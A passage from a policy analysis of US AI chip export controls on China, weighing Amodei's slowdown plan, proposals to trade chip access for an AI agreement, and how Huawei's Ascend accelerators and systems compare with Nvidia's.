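Some arithmetic shows why he treats the controls as a safety measure. Let L be the American lead in months, and let u and c be the American and Chinese rates of progress, each as a fraction of the normal American rate. As long as c is greater than u, China catches up after L / (c − u) months. By then the United States has delayed its own progress by

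delay = L × (1 − u) / (c − u)

If China advances at the normal rate, the delay equals the American lead however sharply the United States slows, so a six-month lead gives a six-month delay. If the controls hold China to three-quarters of the normal rate while American companies advance at half the normal rate, the same lead lasts two years and gives a one-year delay. If China advances no faster than the United States, it never catches up.

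A lead of several months therefore falls short of the year or two that Amodei wants, unless the controls also slow China down. Anthropic's May paper estimated that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about what he wants, by closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation. That helps explain why he asks for more than the existing rules. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to deny China advanced accelerators and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

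In the formula, Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is doubtful if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, so c would fall along with u. If Anthropic is right about how China keeps up, the United States could therefore slow by somewhat more than its lead.

An agreement could serve the same purpose as the controls. If China verifiably matched the American pace, neither country would gain on the other and both could slow for as long as they liked. Amodei accepts that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation, but he would pursue it only "to the extent this is possible" and stresses that China's compliance would be hard to verify. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on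 export controls". He also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He does not propose easing the controls in return for China's cooperation.

### Why supporters would not trade the controls

Many people who hold this view value the lead for its own sake. Anthropic warns that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party automate surveillance and repression, which until now have needed large numbers of willing officials, and that new military capabilities could be deployed within weeks. In January 2026, when Washington was about to allow H200 sales to China, Amodei compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). People who see the chips that way would accept hardly any Chinese promise in exchange for them.

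They also worry that the exchange would be lopsided. The United States can't take back chips once they are running in a Chinese data centre, but China could drop its limits on AI development at any time, perhaps in secret. If it did, the chips would have raised c in the formula above and used up the time the agreement was meant to gain. This objection is weaker for rented compute, which an American operator can cut off, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained.

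Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous because companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government test found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese models have weaker protection against misuse. They are less relevant to loss of control, and the incident that prompted Amodei's September essay happened at an American company.

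A lead also doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for government action and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A government that thinks this way might treat a longer lead as a reason to press on.

Refusing to trade also weakens Washington's bargaining position. If Washington would never grant relief, the probability p in the earlier formula is zero, and China has no reason to concede anything, however much it wants the chips.

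Anthropic also expects the lead to give the United States influence in talks on AI safety, which it thinks go best when the American advantage is large. If China were far behind, it might want limits on American systems it couldn't match, and Washington could offer to slow its own companies in return for Chinese concessions. But China would have to accept being behind for the length of the agreement, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

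### The reaction in China

When a reporter asked about the September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan reports that China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", but this seems mistaken. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry used nearly the same words about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. In that statement the ministry also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI.

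Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre, posed a question from Beijing's point of view: if the United States wants help with safety while restricting access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

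The two aims are compatible when cooperation requires little sacrifice from China. The hotline went ahead in September with the controls in force, and China would benefit from early warning of a dangerous incident whether or not it could buy Nvidia's chips. A slowdown, however, would require China to give up its chance to catch up. Amodei's plan gives it two possible reasons to do so: fear of what uncontrolled AI might do and an American promise to slow down too. Both reasons would be stronger if Beijing believed the United States would keep its promise, but an open effort to widen the lead makes that harder to believe.

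Bauschard raises a more serious danger, citing a warning in a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to matching the full range of human abilities. Amodei regards the lead as a safety margin, but China could see it as a reason to act before it is too late. The warning is speculative, but supporters of the lead need to answer it because their case depends on China believing that the lead could be decisive.

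Chinese critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's on cost and performance. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai found that the proposals in one of his earlier policy essays overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. Some American critics agree. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was already winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

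Anthropic would probably gain from the controls, which weaken its Chinese competitors and may leave more Nvidia chips for American buyers. But other parts of Amodei's plan, such as embedded evaluators and speed limits, would restrict Anthropic too. People outside the AI companies have reached similar conclusions about China. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". McGuire's comparison of chip production also doesn't rely on Anthropic's claims.

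### How long the lead would have to last

Rhodium Group considers the pace of recursive self-improvement the fundamental question in this dispute. Once models can build their successors without human help, the country in front might gain a decisive lead, or the effects might spread over many years. Jensen Huang and others who favour selling to China expect a gradual process. If they are right, a lead of a year or two would give the United States some advantages but would not be decisive, and China would have time to build up its own chip industry.

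Even a decisive turn in AI might come too late to support the argument for keeping the controls. Amodei's window of three to five years ends between late 2029 and late 2031. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to widen the compute gap sharply in 2027, but towards 2030 the gap depends mainly on how many chips China can make. The case for keeping the controls is therefore strongest if the critical period comes by about 2028, the year by which Anthropic, in its paper, expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. If it comes in 2031, China may no longer need the relief from controls that Washington has been refusing to trade.

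## The view that chip access should be used to obtain an AI agreement

Amodei wants China's help in slowing AI down but would not trade chips for it. Other researchers and policy analysts think Washington should be willing to make that trade, or should leave China worse off if it refuses to help. So far the US government has used chip access mainly to get money and minerals. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* that Trump asked Nvidia and AMD for 20% of their revenue from the 2025 sales and settled for 15%, while China promised nothing.

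Only three of the proposals would use chip access to get China to limit AI. One would threaten tighter restrictions, and the other two would make chips a benefit of joining an international agreement. The rest, from export policy analysts, describe ways to sell China chips in controlled amounts without requiring anything on AI risk in return. Negotiators could use the same methods to supply chips in instalments in exchange for an AI agreement.

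### Threatening to hold China back

Salib and a co-author, Simon Goldstein, start from China's position behind the United States in AI. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead and China would give up its chance to close it, so a Chinese government that expected to catch up would do better to refuse. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", seems to describe a bargain in which Washington would refrain from holding back Chinese AI if China agreed to limit its pace.

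The Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* gives an example of the suspicion negotiators would have to overcome. The columnist remarked to a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

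The controls on chips, machines and rented compute are the obvious tools for throttling. The US can gain leverage by offering to relax them, which makes a deal better for China, or by threatening to tighten them, which makes going without a deal worse. One such threat would be strict enforcement, which means ending smuggling, unregulated remote access and H200 licences. Rhodium Group estimates that this would double America's compute advantage over China in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1.

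If a threat alone pushed Beijing into a deal that preserved the American lead, Beijing would still be in second place and would want to leave as soon as the threat weakened. A common ceiling on the size of training runs might last longer, because American companies would reach it first and Chinese companies could keep increasing theirs until they reached it too. Americans who value the lead for its own sake would dislike such a ceiling.

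Washington could also use throttling as the penalty for a breach, provided it could detect one. The threat can work only if Beijing believes that restrictions will follow if it refuses an agreement and won't if it accepts. The November 2026 rule made it more believable that refusal would bring restrictions. So did the Commerce Department's decision that month to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. But Washington took neither step as part of an AI negotiation. If it will tighten the controls whatever China does, China gains nothing by conceding.

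China can also retaliate. Its restrictions on rare earths and magnets in 2025 threatened production lines around the world, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. China's competition regulator also has some power over American companies. It approved the merger of the American software firms Synopsys and Ansys the day before Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, and Rhodium suspects that Beijing got American restraint on chip-design software in return. American soybean growers are exposed too, and by September 2025 they were losing billions of dollars in Chinese sales, according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

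Defenders of throttling can reply that a successful threat never has to be carried out. The threat works only if Beijing thinks Washington would accept the damage, and Washington's retreat on design software in 2025 suggested that it would not. A government that thought uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic would accept a much longer magnet shortage than one bargaining over tariffs, but Beijing would have to be convinced that the US government thinks that way.

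### Selling chips that match China's own

The Biden administration set a fixed performance limit and lowered it over time, an approach Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place". When the Trump administration reopened H20 sales in July 2025, Rhodium saw a possible move to a "sliding scale", in which the limit rises as Huawei's chips improve. Like Huang and Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, or, in his word, to be "addicted" to it.

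Rhodium described this policy without recommending it. Its main objection is that a sliding scale rewards China for making better chips, since each advance forces Washington to relax the limit. Chinese companies would have reason to support Huawei even while they bought from Nvidia. The scale is also a poor tool for negotiating about AI, because the limit loosens as Huawei's chips improve, whatever Beijing does about AI risk, and China won't make concessions for access it expects to get anyway.

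American chips of the same quality as Huawei's still add to China's compute if Huawei can't meet demand. Supporters overlook this when they reply that Washington gives up little by selling a chip that Chinese buyers could get from Huawei.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose limiting both quality and quantity. American companies could sell China chips no better than the best ones Chinese firms make in commercial quantities. Prototypes would not count, so a Chinese company couldn't raise the limit by unveiling a chip it couldn't mass-produce. As of April 2026, the H200 had about 32% more processing power than the chip they considered China's best, Huawei's 910C. A strict version of their rule would therefore have withdrawn the permission BIS had granted in January.

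The second limit would hold total American compute at a fixed multiple of China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio at somewhere between 9 and 12 to 1 and suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1. (Rhodium's gap is smaller, perhaps because it counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is.) John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, prefers 10 to 1, with sales stopping whenever the ratio falls below that level and resuming when it recovers. Both versions come down to the same calculation:

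sales allowed = (American compute ÷ target ratio) − Chinese compute

Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute, China has 100, and the target ratio is 8 to 1. American companies may then sell China 25 units. If Chinese factories add 20 units of their own, the allowance drops to 5, and China still ends up with 125. Higher Chinese output would therefore reduce the number of American chips allowed in, even though a better Chinese chip would let in better American ones. China would gain no compute from expanding its factories unless they added more than 25 units. But if it hid the 20 units, it would end up with 145.

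Chinese output is already hard to measure. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Under Moolenaar's rule, a true ratio of 9 to 1 would permit no sales, while 12 to 1 would let China expand its compute by a fifth. He wants the intelligence agencies to produce an estimate each year, but an error would affect a whole year's orders, and the chips would stay in use for several more years. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the number will be uncertain. They advise officials to decide which mistake they would rather make, and to pick a conservative ratio if selling too much is the greater danger.

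That is a reasonable answer for a policy Washington sets alone. But an agreement would need a number both governments accepted, and Beijing would hardly accept one from American spy agencies. Inspectors in Chinese factories could supply a better number, but Phillips-Robins and Tan don't ask China for inspections or anything else.

A published ratio would still give negotiators something precise to trade. Washington could offer to let the ratio of American to Chinese compute fall from 9:1 to 7:1 in return for limits on Chinese training runs. If China broke those limits, the United States could stop selling chips, but China would keep the ones already delivered. American compute would then need to rise by 29% to restore the old ratio, which would take between four and five months if it doubled every year and China's stood still. It would take longer if China made more chips in the meantime.

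### Releasing chips slowly

When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) argued that the effect depended mainly on how many chips the government let through. An export licence can specify a quantity and an expiry date, and officials can revoke it at will. The Commerce Department could therefore hold back each approval until Beijing made progress on something Washington wanted, by which Phillips-Robins meant rare earths and trade.

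The administration had already used chip access as leverage in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of Nvidia's processors. The first approvals, covering 35,000 chips, took six months, reportedly in part because Lutnick wanted Emirati leaders to make their promised investments in the United States first. The comparison with China is limited, since the Gulf states had no chipmaker comparable to Huawei and their governments weren't discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

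Under an AI agreement, the United States could release each batch of chips after China took a step that Americans could check, such as opening a data centre to inspectors. If China broke the terms, Washington would withhold the next batch, and China would keep only the chips it had already received. This partly answers the objection that the exchange would be lopsided.

Small batches would also win fewer concessions. Phillips-Robins expected that if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad. Such a batch would add little to China's compute, so it would be safe to lose, but Beijing would also concede little to get it. A large batch could instead erode the American lead in compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China would buy more than 2 million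 chips in a year if it could, which would shrink the American advantage from over 10 to 1 to between 1.2 and 5 to 1. The November 2026 rule has since made small batches more attractive to China by closing off some of the compute that Chinese companies could rent instead.

Phillips-Robins was more concerned about allies. For years the United States has pressed Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept economic losses by restricting their sales to China. If Washington sells advanced chips itself, those governments may wonder why they should continue, and the United States can't keep chipmaking machines out of China without them. He would combine chip sales with a complete ban on the more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, but he acknowledged that the Netherlands, which makes them, might refuse.

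### Making chips a benefit of membership

A treaty could also reserve chips for countries that accept its rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models such a scheme on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered countries the peaceful uses of nuclear energy within a system meant to prevent the spread of weapons. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members, and restrict exports of chips and cloud computing so that outsiders couldn't undercut the rules. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members' compliance, members would review one another, and the most influential governments would use their own intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its chip supply.

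The United States and its allies contributed over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so O'Keefe thought they could harm countries by excluding them. His main worry about sharing benefits was that a country might take the chips and models and then leave. He called for benefit-sharing that could withstand such defections but had no finished design for it. He also left open whether China could join, and listed its efforts to build an independent chip industry among the unsolved problems. The scheme gives the strongest incentive to countries that can't make chips, few of which are likely to build the most capable AI.

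*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would include China from the start. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers expect AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (the H200's predecessor) into declared facilities open to inspection.

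Members could generally buy AI chips from one another. For outsiders, the draft sets a presumption of denial on chips and chipmaking machines. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, but the accompanying commentary says members could ban that too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the success of such cloud controls depends on their scope, the technical means of enforcing them and how governments define a cloud service as an export. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight treaty proposals and found export controls on AI chips in three, but limits on outsiders' cloud access only in this draft.

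Losing chips would be one of the milder penalties. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could demand extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions if it found a violation. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities. A country withdrawing from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines.

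The council would act by consensus, so either China or the United States could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by letting both countries run their own verification and by allowing individual members to take protective action without the council's prior approval. Either country could then respond to cheating, but doing so could lead to war between nuclear powers.

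The terms on chips would be mixed for China. Chinese companies could buy accelerators made in Taiwan, but the ban on large training runs would reduce what they could do with them. Any transfer of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval, so Washington would have a veto. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. China would have to accept that restriction while its factories were behind, so it would have fewer good chips of its own if the treaty later collapsed. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises policies that "assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access" to technology the United States controls, and this part of the treaty would require that trade.

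In return, China would get chips, and the ceiling on training would also bind American companies. Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A Chinese government that feared losing the race, or feared the technology itself, might accept a weaker chip industry in exchange for these terms. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

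Inspectors would struggle to find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, over 600 times the treaty's threshold for declaring a cluster. The research group Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but it looked only for large sites. It has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Whistleblowers and sales records might help inspectors find some of the rest. If China makes many more chips before a treaty takes effect, inspectors will have more to find.

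### How much each proposal depends on a Chinese shortage

| Proposal | Offer or threat | Asked of China | Reversible? | Dependence on China lacking good chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Threat | A slower pace of AI development | Yes | High for chips and rented compute, lower for machines |
| Sliding scale | Offer | Nothing on AI | Future sales only | High: buyers need American chips only while Chinese ones are scarce |
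| Pegged and capped sales | Offer | Nothing on AI | Future sales only | High: the allowance shrinks as Chinese output grows |
| Slow release | Offer | Minerals or trade | Future batches only | High |
| Chips for Peace | Offer, with expulsion | Safety regulation | Future supply only | High |
| Draft treaty | Offer to members, threat to outsiders | A ceiling on training, with inspections | Partly: a country that leaves must give up hardware | Moderate: inspections and a shared ceiling matter more |

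The bargaining value of selling China chips under a quality limit depends more on how many chips China can make than on how good they are. If Huawei matched the H200 but could make only a few hundred thousand accelerators a year, Beijing might still concede something for a million more. If Huawei could fill every order, the older offer of H200s would lose most of its value. The draft treaty is less vulnerable to growth in Chinese production because it would put Chinese factories under the same monitoring as TSMC's and halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor.

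All the proposals for an AI agreement assume that China would accept limits on AI if offered enough in return. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* doubts this, arguing that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a poor model because Beijing is far less likely to accept agreements that would constrain its AI development. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, also considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, takes the September summit as a sign that neither country intends to slow down.

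Washington has no recorded offer of chips for a slowdown, so none of this shows how China would respond to one. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns and an exchange of research, which the two governments could attempt without changing the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. If an AI accident gave them one, they might accept limits for their own safety and ask for fewer chips in return.

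## How Chinese accelerators compare with Nvidia's

Chinese accelerators reduce the value of relief from US chip controls only if they can do the work that Chinese companies would otherwise give to Nvidia's chips. They often can when the work is running finished models. Training the most capable models is harder, and Nvidia's chips still dominated that work in 2026.

### What makes an accelerator useful

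Manufacturers rate a chip's arithmetic speed in operations per second, and the rating depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that 16-bit arithmetic is faster than 32-bit arithmetic, takes up less of the chip and needs half the memory. In chips designed for 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, speed typically doubles again each time the number of bits halves. A chip advertised at 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) may be no better than one advertised at 1 petaflop if the larger figure is for 4-bit numbers and the smaller for 8-bit ones. TPP, the measure in the export rules, corrects for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits.

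Memory capacity determines how many chips it takes to hold a model. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, said at a press session that today's foundation models have around 5 trillion parameters, according to Huawei's record of the session, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026). Holding that many parameters in memory at 8 bits each takes 36 Nvidia H200s. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, so they sit idle if the links between them are slow.

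Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters most when a model is writing an answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters involved. For a single user, this sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If a chip has to read 40 gigabytes from memory to generate each token, it can generate at most 100 tokens a second with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, and at most 40 with 1.6 terabytes a second. Operators serve many users at once so that each read contributes to several answers, but bandwidth often still limits output.

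Running a model, called inference, has two stages. In prefill, the model processes everything the user has sent, which takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth. In decode, it writes the answer, and bandwidth matters more. Training uses thousands of chips for weeks and needs fast arithmetic, fast memory and fast links between chips all at once.

### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

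Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced a three-year plan for the Ascend series in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). His colleague David Wang gave new dates in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the revised specifications. The table gives the manufacturers' own ratings, with speeds in petaflops. The memory figures for the 950PR are the planned ones reported by Wccftech.

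| Chip | Status in autumn 2026 | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Shipped | 0.3 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | Shipped | 2.0 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B300 (best of 2025) | Shipped | about 5 | about 14 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Huawei 910C | Shipped | 0.8 (runs at its 16-bit speed) | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
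| Huawei 950PR | Shipping in limited numbers | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Huawei 950DT | In testing | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Huawei 960DT | Plan: early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Huawei 960PR | Plan: third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Huawei 970 | Plan: 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| Huawei 980 | Plan: 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 8.0 |

Two Huawei executives gave different accounts of the 950 series on the same day. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Wang told Huawei's annual conference on 17 September that 950 systems were already in commercial use at scale. Xu told journalists that the supply of the 950PR was "not very big" and that systems built on the 950DT, the training version, were still in testing, with large-scale supply due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Wang may have meant systems used for inference. Xu's account is safer to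 rely on because it is more specific and less flattering to Huawei.

The 950PR is better than the H20 at the prefill stage of inference, because it has more than three times the arithmetic speed, but worse at the decode stage, because it has only 40% of the memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for prefill and recommender systems, with a cheaper type of memory. The 950DT matches or beats the H20 on every rating in the table. It has half the H200's arithmetic speed and five-sixths of its memory bandwidth.

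The 950 series has a TPP of about 8,000, down from roughly 12,000 for the older 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in December 2025 that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips, or that TSMC might have made most of the silicon in the 910C. Despite its lower TPP, the 950 is about a quarter faster than the 910C with 8-bit floating-point numbers and two and a half times as fast with 4-bit ones. Developers increasingly use these formats, but the 910C has no circuits for them and so gains no speed from them. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip and puts its performance at about half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

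The 960DT would be a bigger change. In December 2025 the Council did not expect Huawei to surpass the H200 until the end of 2027, the date then on Huawei's roadmap. Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward by three quarters. Its TPP of about 16,000 would slightly exceed the H200's, and its memory bandwidth would be twice as high. That bandwidth would also exceed the ceiling in the January 2026 export rule, so Huawei would be selling Chinese companies a chip that, on paper, Nvidia could not sell them under the rule's relaxed terms.

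However, a chip may not be widely available until months after its planned launch. Huawei planned the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and it entered mass production in April, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). The delay was short, but the chip was still scarce in September. If the 960DT follows the same course, few customers will have it before late 2027.

Nvidia is improving too. In late 2025 its best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and the Council expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI gives nearly the same figure for 2027 and expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei plans to increase 8-bit speed about sevenfold between the 950 and the 980, doubling it roughly every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, although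 its chips have also gained speed from lower precision. To meet its plan, Huawei would have to improve faster than Nvidia has, using Chinese factories that lack the best lithography machines.

### What the 60% figure measures

A chip's rated performance is a maximum, and real workloads reach only part of it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that researchers at DeepSeek found the 910C to perform 60% as well as an H100. The Council doesn't give the model, precision or number of chips used, and its appendix names the H200 as the comparison instead. Tom's Hardware, covering the Council's analysis, describes the figure as inference performance. Its article *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* also gives 60% for inference, attributing it to reports from China, and adds that training was more difficult. The figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate for inference, and it isn't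 evidence that the 910C trains models at 60% of the H100's speed.

What the result means depends on which Nvidia chip DeepSeek used. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has faster memory. The 910C's memory bandwidth is almost equal to the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second but only two-thirds of the H200's. If DeepSeek used an H200, slower memory could explain most of the 910C's shortfall. If it used an H100, the likelier causes are immature software or chips that fall short of their specifications. Huawei can improve software on chips it has already sold, but faster memory requires a new chip.

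The Council points out that the 910C has 80% of the H200's TPP, so it performs further below its rating than Nvidia's chip does. The Council takes this as evidence that comparing chips by their ratings, as it does itself, overstates Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's. That may not be true of the 950, which has a different design and memory.

### Linking chips together

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, leonliao describes this as turning a gap between individual chips into a systems engineering problem. Huawei had plenty of relevant experience from making telephone and internet equipment.

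Huawei's first large system of this kind, which its cloud business offers as CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 of the 910C chips and delivers up to 300 petaflops. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 chips, delivers about 180 at 16 bits. TMTPost's *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair* cites SemiAnalysis's conclusion that Huawei's chip was a generation behind, while its system was a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD were selling. But Huawei's system needs more than five times as many accelerators as Nvidia's, and TweakTown's *Huawei unveils next-gen Ascend 920 AI chip* reports that it uses 3.9 times as much power. It uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic.

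China can probably supply the electricity, since the Council on Foreign Relations considers it at least equal to the United States in power generation. Chips are harder to spare, and an Nvidia system would do the same work with hundreds fewer accelerators, leaving the rest for another customer.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the successor system, will link up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips. At full size it fills 160 cabinets, 32 of which contain only communications equipment, and takes up 1,000 square metres. In 2025 Xu compared it with the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned for late 2026, and said Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times as much computing power. By his figures, each Huawei processor has about an eighth of the computing power of each Nvidia processor. Nvidia was then counting every package as two processors, so one package has about as much computing power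 as 17 Huawei chips. Xu also compared 160 Huawei cabinets with a single Nvidia cabinet, although Nvidia's customers connect many cabinets.

The stronger argument for Huawei's design is about communication between cabinets. 母 (2026), in *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, quotes Xu as saying that each chip in Nvidia's NVL72 can exchange 1.8 terabytes of data a second inside the cabinet but only 0.2 with chips outside it. Huawei's equipment can exchange up to 0.8 terabytes a second between cabinets. Nvidia also uses different communication protocols inside and outside the cabinet, and Liao said that converting data between them takes at least a microsecond. Huawei uses a single protocol, UnifiedBus, and Liao put its equivalent step at about 150 nanoseconds.

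Wang said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary servers. In a simulation by one of Huawei's laboratories, a cluster built from groups of about 4,000 linked chips used 2.75 times as much of its theoretical speed as one built from eight-chip servers. Eliminating communication that takes up 40% of training time would make training only 1.67 times as fast, so either communication took much longer in the simulated servers or the larger groups saved time in other ways. The eight-chip servers are also a weak baseline, because Nvidia's best systems link 72 chips.

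Larger systems fail more often. If a chip broke down once in five years on average, a cluster of 256,000 chips would lose one about every ten minutes, and training would stop unless the system could work around the fault. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so Huawei relies on optical links, which have been less reliable. He said Huawei had made them 100 times more reliable by redesigning the components and detecting faults within about 100 nanoseconds.

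In September 2026 Huawei announced Peerium, a design that it said would let a million processors work as one computer. The processors calculate in parallel, exchange results and wait for one another before starting the next step. Peerium arranges these steps in groups within larger groups. It also gives all the system's memory one set of addresses, so one processor can use another's memory directly.

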